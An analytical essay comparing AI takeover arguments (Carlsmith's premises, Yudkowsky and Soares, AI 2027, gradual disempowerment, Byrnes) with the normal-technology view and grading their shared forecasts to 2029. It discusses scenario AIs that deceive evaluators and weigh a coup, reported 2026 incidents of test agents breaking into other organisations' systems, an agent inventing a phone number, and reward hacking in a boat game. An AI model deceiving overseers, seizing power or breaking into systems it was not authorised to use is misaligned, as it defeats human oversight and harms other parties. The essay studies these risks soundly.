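Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, rather than writing its aims into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these aims to match the purpose of the training only loosely. For example, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and they now make sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed aims would have better uses for the world's resources than keeping people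 alive, and that people would lose any fight against it.

The book gives no date for any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easier to predict where a process will end than when, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing the path of each molecule. The claim in the title depends almost entirely on capability, but it doesn't cover a superintelligence that engineers understood and built with methods unlike today's.

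Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim doesn't cover systems weaker than superintelligence. If AI stayed below that level until 2060 and spread as slowly as electricity did, that would be consistent with both their claim and most of what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. If superintelligence is impossible, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the claim will never apply to any system, but that wouldn't show it was wrong about what a superintelligent machine would do.

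The claim also leaves open whether something less than superintelligence would be enough for a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which starts acting against people while it is still well short of superintelligence and only reaches it later. So they don't think people are safe from weaker systems, though they are most confident about what would happen with superintelligence.

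### Carlsmith's lower bar

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for worrying about takeover into six premises, so that readers can see which of them they doubt. By 2070, on this argument:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three particular abilities.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
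4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The abilities in the first premise set the capability level for the other premises. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model must be good enough for the system to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the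 program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but doesn't meet this last requirement, because it models only the game board.

Carlsmith says such a system needn't be superintelligent, or even "human-level AI" or "AGI". One that designed weapons and ran political campaigns better than anyone alive would qualify even if it were worse than people at other tasks. The system can also consist of many smaller systems working together.

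Carlsmith set the threshold low, choosing abilities that he thinks a dangerous system would probably need, and he acknowledges that some systems with those abilities might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold would include all the dangerous systems and no others. One difficulty is that the power a skill brings depends on its surroundings. Hacking, for instance, brings more power in a world that relies on computers, and less if the defenders are good at it too.

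Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. He put the first at about 65% and all six together at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. His original numbers imply about an 8% chance (5/65) of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible by then. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain given superintelligence. The two estimates are compatible if systems of Carlsmith's kind usually don't lead to superintelligence by 2070.

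Carlsmith notes that his main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts his premises and replaces "By 2070" with "the not-too-distant future", and the rest of the argument still works. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, Carlsmith's claim about that date will fail, but someone could make the same argument about 2100.

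### Takeover without systems smarter than people

Whether a takeover requires AI beyond the human level depends partly on whether "beyond the human level" describes one copy of a system or all its copies together. Training a human expert takes decades and produces only one expert. Training an AI system is expensive too, but its owner can then run as many copies as there are chips for, and each copy may think much faster than a person. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. This is equivalent to 1.5 million such coders working at normal speed, even if no copy is cleverer than the best of them.

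Copies of an AI system may also work together unusually well. AI 2027 predicts that copies of Agent-4 will form fewer factions than people in any human organisation, and it doesn't expect individual copies to mind being shut down. Keeping a conspiracy secret would be very hard for 1.5 million people, but perhaps not for copies of one system that share a memory.

The same scenario also gives reasons to doubt that a large number of copies would be enough for a takeover. Agent-3's enormous workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because the copies have to wait for experiments and lack judgment about which ones to run. An attempt to gain political power would have bottlenecks of its own. Agent-5 has 400,000 copies, all far better than people at AI research, and it still considers a coup too risky in December 2027. In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off Agent-4's shared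 memory, and the isolated copies give contradictory answers when researchers question them. This suggests that the AI 2027 team don't think human-level copies could take over through numbers alone, though none of it is evidence about real systems.

The first point of agreement in the joint Asterisk essay is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. But according to a footnote, the AI 2027 side think AI might stop being normal "somewhat before the first strong AGI", especially if years pass between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all jobs.

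With that footnote, strong AGI no longer clearly separates the two accounts. If AI could do 90% of jobs as well as the best people but couldn't learn the other 10%, it would still count as normal under the joint essay's headline, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues might disagree. "Not normal" could mean many things, including a wave of unemployment or research several times faster than today's. The footnote includes no claim that people would lose control at this stage.

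*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a superhuman system or a plot to seize power. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence that doesn't rest on anyone's goodwill. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, while one funded by oil can more easily ignore them.

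If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles, that influence shrinks. A company that replaces its staff with AI may be acting sensibly, and competitors that refuse may go out of business. The changes can reinforce one another. For example, once companies earn most of their money without human workers, they can spend it on lobbying for rules that suit them, and voters who no longer produce much have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could end up unable to change course without anyone choosing that outcome or any AI scheming to bring it about.

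This scenario fits the definition of a takeover only loosely, because people permanently lose control of their future when they wouldn't have wanted to, but there may be no AI system that has gained it. AI has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace ordinary people in most of the economy and much of government, though no single system has to outperform the best humans. Carlsmith requires AI to be capable at a narrower range of tasks, but at a higher level.

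Gradual disempowerment also depends on diffusion, whereas the takeover in AI 2027 hardly does. Companies and governments have to adopt AI widely first, so if diffusion takes decades, disempowerment will too. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale therefore doesn't count against it. To reject it, they have to argue that people will keep the work of directing and checking AI, and that this work will give them enough influence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition will push people out of those jobs as well once AI can do them more cheaply.

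### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI companies reported that their own agents had acted on other organisations' computers without permission. The most serious case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI and METR both described the incident in reports that August. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

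These cases show that a developer can temporarily lose control of its agents' behaviour before AI reaches strong AGI. In AI 2027, the signs that an AI is working against its makers come from careful tests inside the company, whereas the real agents' behaviour reached other organisations.

But these were not takeovers, even small ones, because the agents gained temporary access to some computers rather than lasting control over humanity's future. People at OpenAI could still decide whether their models kept running and learning, which people in the race ending can no longer do by 2028.

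An agent's reason for seeking access also matters. Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek to gain or keep power can do a lot of harm, but people can usually notice and correct the harm because the AI won't try to hold on to power when they step in. An agent that breaks into a website during a hacking test may only be trying to succeed in the test, whereas Agent-4 avoids anything dramatic so that people will keep trusting it with more. If so, that is somewhat reassuring about the 2026 agents but less so about later ones, because a system that pursues a narrow goal without regard for limits might seek more lasting kinds of power once it can plan further ahead.

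The incidents therefore support the early part of the takeover argument, that developers can end up using systems that exceed their authority. They provide little evidence about Carlsmith's fifth premise, that such behaviour will grow until people can't reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the failures came from badly contained tests, and that companies can improve containment. The two sides disagree about whether better containment would still work against a much more capable system.

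### Can today's systems count against the claim?

The exception for a future "discontinuity" could protect the normal-technology view from contrary evidence, and a capability threshold can protect a takeover claim in the same way. If a new model is released and no takeover follows, proponents can always say that the model was not capable enough.

Good behaviour may not count as evidence either. In AI 2027, researchers record fewer lies from Agent-3 as training goes on, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. By 2028 the people who predicted disaster are "the butt of jokes", although the disaster is well under way. If an honest AI and a deceptive one would behave the same way, we can't tell from behaviour which one we have. But observations that we would make whether or not a theory is true also don't support that theory.

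The AI 2027 team can partly reply that their scenario includes many dated predictions. They forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They also forecast that AI in early 2026 would match a top professional team at hacking tasks that take such a team four hours. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when the superhuman coder, the milestone on which everything later in the story depends, will arrive.

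AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. One of the main reasons is that the team now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. This public revision is evidence that they are not defending 2027 at all costs.

But these predictions mostly test how fast AI improves. If coding automation comes late, the predicted takeover moves later too, and the claim about what superintelligence would do is unaffected. Automation arriving on time would show that the team was right about coding, but it would give us very little evidence about whether the resulting machines would turn against people.

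The AI's goals are the part of the scenario that matters most for takeover and the hardest part to test. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the team had no alignment forecast comparable to their takeoff forecast. They listed goals that an AI might end up with and chose one, which he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said the assumption that the AI would be misaligned was probably just the team's median view when they started, and that he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. He would like to see careful forecasts of AI goals but thinks they would be very hard to make.

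Present evidence can bear on a claim about future systems if the claim depends on something researchers can study now. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is about superintelligence, but one of their reasons is about today's training methods, which they think cannot reliably give a system the aims its makers intend. Their argument would be considerably weaker if researchers learned to read a system's aims from its internal workings and found, across many models, that training had produced the intended ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

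## Doubts about present methods, and people who expect both futures in turn

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with roughly current techniques. Many people who aren't worried about superintelligence say these techniques will never produce it. They are usually talking about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

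The claim that language models will not reach human level is about one method. It doesn't imply a date for human-level AI, because somebody might find a better method next year or next century, and it doesn't limit what AI can eventually do. Concluding from it that there is no hurry requires the further assumption that a better method is a long way off, and concluding that there is no danger requires an assumption about how the resulting systems would behave.

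Narayanan and Kapoor are not making this claim, though readers sometimes think they are. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that their thesis is "not specific to large language models or any particular kind of AI", which is why the title isn't "AI as *a* Normal Technology".

In the joint Asterisk essay, they doubt that a company can reach strong AGI by scaling up language models in a laboratory. In the guide, they add that self-improving AI would require solving more research problems than they had realised, and that the AI community may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. If a company built strong AGI from a language model next year, that would refute the first doubt but not their main argument, which is about diffusion.

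### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun is the best-known person who does limit his claims to particular methods. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that is trying a different approach.

LeCun explains his objection in an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Predicting text is manageable because a model can give a probability to each of a limited number of words. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants systems that reduce what they see to an abstract summary and predict the summary instead, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking each molecule. A system with what he calls a world model could predict how an action would change the world, so it could try out plans before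 acting on them. He thinks a pure language model can't plan in this way and fails on unusual questions its training didn't cover.

The evidence on whether language models form world models is mixed, and it suggests that a model can predict sequences well without having a good one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, yet its internal activity came to represent the board. In a more recent experiment, researchers trained models on driving directions in New York until the predictions were nearly flawless, but the models' internal picture of the city was full of nonsensical routes.

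LeCun has made separate claims about methods, dates and ultimate limits. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). That claim has no date, but he gave one in an April lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. This rules out human-level AI until about 2031. He also told Manyika that he had "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

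LeCun has separate reasons for being calm about the risks. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the break-ins of 2026 on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.

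He also said in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software is important because the events of AI 2027 begin there. The scenario doesn't need language models to become superintelligent themselves, since models that can do original work in programming may help researchers find the method that LeCun thinks is missing.

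Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, also doubts current methods. In *The last few months have been devastating* (2025), he called anyone who thinks the current approach is close to AGI "delusional". In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he allows that AGI could still bring the revolution that language models have failed to deliver. He thinks AGI will need symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic) alongside neural networks.

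Marcus and LeCun both think language models are a dead end, but they disagree about whether those models are safe. Marcus told Axios that "you can't really align" them, while LeCun said in Seoul that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers.

Claims about methods can also be hard to test, because it isn't obvious where one method ends and another begins. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus points out that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool. If such a tool reached human level, he could say that the hybrid approach he recommended had worked. LeCun similarly says that a system is no longer a pure language model once a second network picks the best of the model's many attempts. Both could therefore be right about language models alone even if systems built around them reached human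 level, though the distinction would matter little to people who lost their jobs to those systems.

### How long a replacement might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog, Alexander accepts the claim about methods for the sake of argument and asks how much delay it would imply. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the wait for the next breakthrough will be about as long as the time since the last comparable one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years.

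Alexander's numbers fit a formula in which, if *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). With *T* = 9, that is 25% within three years (3/12) and 50% within nine. With *T* = 16, it reaches 25% in a little over five years. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning should put the chance of finding it in the next three to five years at about 25%.

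The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer will take more than 27 years, arriving after 2053. Alexander thinks the rule, if anything, predicts too late a date, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI may soon join them. But the rule assumes that a single advance will be enough, and it uses no information about the problem itself. It is therefore stronger evidence that the timing of a new method is uncertain than that one will arrive soon.

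Alexander also argues that a new method would spread faster than the last one did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building bigger models, and they now have the computing power. This seems right if the new method can run on the same chips and learn from data that companies already have. LeCun's approach may need data they don't have. According to *Transformer*, world models need data such as first-person video of ordinary tasks, and startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

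### Byrnes: a normal world until the sudden end

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, agrees with LeCun that language models will never reach superintelligence. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a more sudden takeover than the one in AI 2027. "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in a fairly simple way that language models lack. The instructions for building a brain must fit into our rather small genome, and people with the same basic brain design have invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that somebody could write a program that learns this way, and he guesses that it would need so little computing power that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it to human level.

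Byrnes also expects the step from an AI system that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent to take at most two years. Language models got good quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. Making such a system useful would be hard, but once it reached human level, the same learning process would take it further. Byrnes guesses that the step to superintelligence would take researchers between zero and 30 person-years of work, whereas he reads AI 2027 as assuming millions.

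Until then, Byrnes expects a world much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe for the near future. Language models get better and cheaper, and people take them for granted and complain about them. He expects the new kind of AI "probably" in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. If it came in 2050, an economist who predicted slow, ordinary change would have been right for 25 years.

But Byrnes disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens next. They hold that risks come from deploying AI, whereas he expects superintelligence to appear during testing, before anyone deploys it. He also rejects the assumption that somebody must adapt AI to each new industry. People can learn to run a restaurant or operate an unfamiliar machine without a research project, and he thinks the brain-like AI he envisions could too.

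Byrnes's case has obvious weak points. The brain shows that such a way of learning exists, but it doesn't show that we will find it soon or that it will run on a gaming card. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy, argued that developers could combine a new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes answered some objections of this kind in advance, but he doesn't argue for his premise that language models will fall short, and he admits that he could be wrong. In a note added in July 2026, he defends his view that a brain-like system would not need the long series of improvements that language models have had.

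One of his readers drew the opposite lesson from the same premise. This reader wrote that language models are the only reason anyone expects AGI soon, so if they fail, we can breathe "a big sigh of relief". The reader added that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's secret yet. Another reader replied that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000, and might cost $30,000 in five years, so many more people can afford to experiment. But this second reader thought such considerations alone shouldn't push the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

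The first reader is partly right. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 because of language models, and then lost faith in them, should now expect it later. But a 25% chance within a decade is still high for an event that might kill everyone, and LeCun's doubts about methods can't make that chance smaller. To argue that it is smaller, he needs his other claim, that whatever replaces language models will improve gradually.

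LeCun thinks world models would make AI safer, and he told an audience at Brown University that a system which cannot predict the results of its actions "might be dangerous". But Carlsmith counts planning with a model of the world among the abilities that make an AI dangerous. Foresight that helps a system avoid accidents could also help it avoid being switched off, so whether foresight makes the system safer depends on its goals.

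Language models may have an advantage there. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that they pick up a rough average of human values from human writing. A system that learns mainly by trial and error lacks that starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, the AI in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by selling models trained on human text first. If he is right, people who fear a takeover have reason to hope that language models keep improving.

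### Slow years first, explosive years later

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, expects two very different periods, and his forecast doesn't depend on a change in AI methods. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in the same month as AI 2027, he argued that AI that could do all remote work was probably about twenty years away. He thinks AI still lacks many abilities that work requires, and that developers will add them over many years by building more computing power. He doubts that AI could skip this process by improving its own software, because research requires experiments that need chips.

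After that, he expects the economy to change beyond recognition. In a 2023 paper on explosive growth, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered what would happen if AI could broadly replace human labour. A richer economy cannot simply manufacture more human workers, but it could spend its extra output on chips to run more AI workers, which would produce still more output. They found it plausible, though far from certain, that growth would become about ten times faster. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one growing at 30% takes less than three.

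Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described himself in December 2025 as moderately bearish about AI in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He was bearish mainly because language models don't learn on the job. A human assistant gets better over months by noticing mistakes and picking up how an office works, but a model begins each task about where it began the last. In June 2025 he had given even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected rapid change after that, because copies of an AI doing different jobs could pool everything they learned.

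By autumn 2026 Patel's emphasis had shifted. He now compares AI research to mathematics, where, by his account, AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI could improve as quickly at AI research because in both fields developers can check the results and let a model practise thousands of times. He still expects a slow period followed by an explosive one, but the slow period now looks much shorter.

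A person can also expect extremely capable AI without expecting an intelligence explosion. If AI merely kept improving at its present rate, it might outperform people in most fields within a couple of decades, and it could seem godlike to people living through the change whether or not it had written its own successors. The economic effects could still come in jumps. A factory gains nothing from electricity until switching is worth the cost, then gains a great deal in a few years and levels off. If each industry reached that point with AI at a different time, national statistics could look fairly normal while one profession after another was upended. The argument's weak point is its assumption that progress will continue at its present rate, which LeCun and Marcus deny for language models.

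### Can the two views be combined?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the guide to AI as Normal Technology that seeking a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They say the two views rest on different accounts of cause and effect, so readers can't combine parts of each.

Some combinations of forecasts are inconsistent. For example, someone who expects hospitals and courts to adopt AI slowly, however capable it becomes, cannot also expect AI to transform them within two years of reaching human level without explaining why adoption would be so fast.

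Erdil and Patel don't have this problem, because they never accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the slow years. They think AI is changing the economy slowly because it isn't good enough yet. Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for missing abilities. He argued that an AI that really resembled a human employee would be easier to bring into a company than a person, since it could read all the company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it was trained. On his account, slow adoption would no longer be a barrier once AI had the missing abilities. Byrnes avoids the problem in another way, because the AI he describes can take over without anyone adopting it.

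So the warning holds for people who mix causes, but it doesn't rule out expecting the two futures one after the other. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Erdil and Patel don't hold a middle position. Erdil and Patel agree with AI 2027 about what very capable AI would do, and mostly disagree about when it will exist. Their near-term forecasts may match the normal-technology view for years without supporting its explanation.

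Some people who expect superintelligence make the opposite complaint, that there is no stable middle position. They think either progress stops, because AI reaches a technical limit or people decide to halt it, or AI becomes so capable that today's laws, jobs and politics no longer matter. So to them it makes no sense to plan for a world in which AI has transformed science but regulators still take ten years to approve a new product.

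Byrnes gives a more detailed version of this argument. He imagines that AI of ordinary human ability spreads around the world for five years before anything smarter appears. Those systems would take up some of the opportunities for gaining power, such as unsecured computers, but a superintelligence could still outbid or crush them when it arrived. He thinks adding more intermediate steps wouldn't prevent this, because at least one of them would still be a big enough jump for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

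This shows at most that a middle period would end, which Erdil already expects, not that it would be short. A world with widespread AI and no superintelligence could last thirty years and then collapse in one, and those thirty years would matter a great deal for most people's careers and most governments' plans. To show that the period must be short, Byrnes needs both his guess that the last step takes two years or less and a reason to think the new method will come early in his range of 5 to 25 years.

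## What both sides predicted up to 2029, and the record so far

Kokotajlo's team expect AI to transform the world within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. Yet in 2025, when members of both groups looked for a strong disagreement about the near term, they couldn't find one. Their joint essay in Asterisk contains predictions for the years up to 2029 that all five signatories accept.

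### A workshop in search of a disagreement

The search took place at a closed CSET workshop in July 2025 on using AI to do AI research. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included Kapoor, Carlini and Thomas Larsen, one of AI 2027's five authors. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported on the discussions in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026). Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier.

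The two groups kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- In an explosion, AI does more and more of the research, and each gain in speed helps to remove the next obstacle. AI might first make research 20% faster, then ten times, then a thousand times.
- In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the research, but the faster research doesn't yield enough to keep the gains compounding, so capabilities level off.
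- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.
- In an expanding pie, automating some tasks keeps revealing new ones that only people can do, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

Amdahl's law shows why early evidence can fit several of these views. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes it at most ten times as fast. In AI 2027, research goes four times as fast in March 2027, which would require automating only 75% of the work. Someone who believes in a permanent bottleneck could accept that figure and still expect progress to stall soon afterwards.

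Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain unwelcome evidence as temporary. For example, the AI models of 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress might see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress might blame the software that connects the model to the computer. Similarly, a growing share of automated tasks could mean that automation is speeding up further automation, or only that developers are automating the easiest tasks first.

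Both explanations become less convincing if they are still needed years later. If models still can't use a mouse after three rounds of better software, the software was probably not the problem. If AI takes over one supposedly hard task after another, it becomes difficult to argue that only easy tasks could be automated. In a fast scenario, though, there may not be years to wait for this evidence.

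### What they agreed on, and how firmly

Some of the joint essay's predictions are much stronger claims than others. A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, and it "saturates" when AI matches or beats human experts on all its tasks.

| Prediction | How firmly they put it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most existing benchmarks will saturate in the next few years | "Likely" | On course |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | "Possible" | On course |
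| AI will still regularly fail at tasks that people find fairly simple | "Probably" | Open |
| At the end of 2029, AI won't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | None of them "would be that surprised" | Open |
| Strong AGI will not arrive before 2029 | "Probably" | Open |
| In early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025 | "Probably" | Open |
| In early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently | No hedge | Strained |
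| Before strong AGI, AI will not be able to work alone for long periods | No hedge | Strained |
| Before strong AGI, automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | No hedge | Open |

The predictions that something is "possible" can hardly be proved wrong. Even if some benchmark is still unbeaten in 2029, it will have been possible in 2025 that all of them would be beaten by then. The sentence about booking a flight is an even weaker prediction because it only describes how the signatories would feel, so it would not be wrong even if AI booked everyone's flights perfectly in 2029.

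Two people can easily agree on statements like these while expecting different things. According to a footnote, the AI 2027 team think the flaws that may keep AI out of work demanding very high reliability will plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. Another footnote limits the claim about booking a flight to whether AI will be as dependable as a human travel agent, who might book a flight at an inconvenient hour but would not send you to London instead of Paris.

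The unhedged predictions commit the signatories to more, and two of them already look doubtful. On a generous reading, the "probably" in the sentence before the prediction about science might also apply to it. No such hedge covers the prediction about long periods of work, although nobody defined "long".

### Benchmarks and everyday tasks

The benchmark predictions have held up well so far. In spring 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had begun to saturate most major benchmarks and was close to saturating many of their replacements. They quote Anthropic's statement, in the documentation for its model Mythos Preview, that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". They still counted Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions that the joint essay had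 named, as unsaturated. Developers have released stronger models since.

Everyday tasks are harder to judge, because an assistant that usually works can still be unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app, which meant writing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and getting through Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. But it lost track of login details it already had, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one.

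The experiment cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied, and these checks accounted for most of the rest.

The joint essay had raised concerns about this sort of assistant, which gets most of the way through a task and then does something no sensible person would. The researchers suggest that the agent may have made up the number because they had told it that it was being tested, so it might have behaved better with a real customer. The test was also a single attempt, so it can show that an agent is able to publish an app but not how often it would succeed.

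Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a longer test, in which versions of Claude managed a small shop. The first version lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving everything away. This fits another paper by several of the same researchers, which found that agents' average accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability. People who expect fast progress can cite how quickly the shopkeeper improved, but its remaining errors also give some support to those who expect slow adoption.

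According to a commenter on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in a published debate that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The account is second-hand, but this test is more useful than most of the joint predictions because it gives a date and specifies an outcome that Narayanan didn't expect. OpenAI launched a candidate, an always-on agent called Dots, in autumn 2026. The blogger thezvi was trying it out at the time of *AI #188* and had not yet decided whether it was useful.

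### Long work and scientific discovery

By the joint essay's first anniversary, agents had worked alone for days at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues collect several examples. In January 2026 an engineer at the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. They ran for a week without interruption and wrote over a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary users. In February OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex worked for 25 hours on a design tool. The same month, Carlini, who had drafted the joint essay a few months before, used Claude, at a cost of about $20,000, to produce a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, though users complained that it failed on a beginner's first program without extra setup.

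So the prediction that AI could not work alone for long periods is wrong if "work alone" means running for days and producing something substantial. It could still be right if the phrase means doing a person's job for weeks without anyone having to salvage the result. Most of these projects were unusually well suited to AI, because an agent can run a compiler against thousands of existing tests and see at once what it got wrong. The prediction in the joint essay was presumably about ordinary work, where such tests rarely exist, but the essay doesn't say so.

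The prediction about science became harder to defend in October 2026, when OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, it included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, and the AI used about three hours of heavy computing per question on average. He called it "the biggest day (so far!) in the history of mathematics". Many of the results came with computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors.

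If most of the solutions hold up, the signatories could defend their prediction only by leaning on the words "independently" and "science". People had posed the problems, and AI had to solve them, not decide what was worth asking. Mathematics also needs no laboratory. These are real differences, but I doubt many readers of the 2025 essay took the prediction to allow for 90 open problems by the following autumn. (A chemist might feel less impressed.)

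Both groups signed the prediction, so if it fails, both were wrong. Their mistake would be expecting too little from AI, which is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they concede that they underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Even a large number of proofs does not weaken their main argument, that effects on society lag behind capabilities.

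### The world in early 2029

It is too early to grade the predictions about strong AGI and the state of the world in 2029. The AI 2027 team accepted the prediction about strong AGI "only barely". Between AI 2027 and the joint essay they signed seven months later, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

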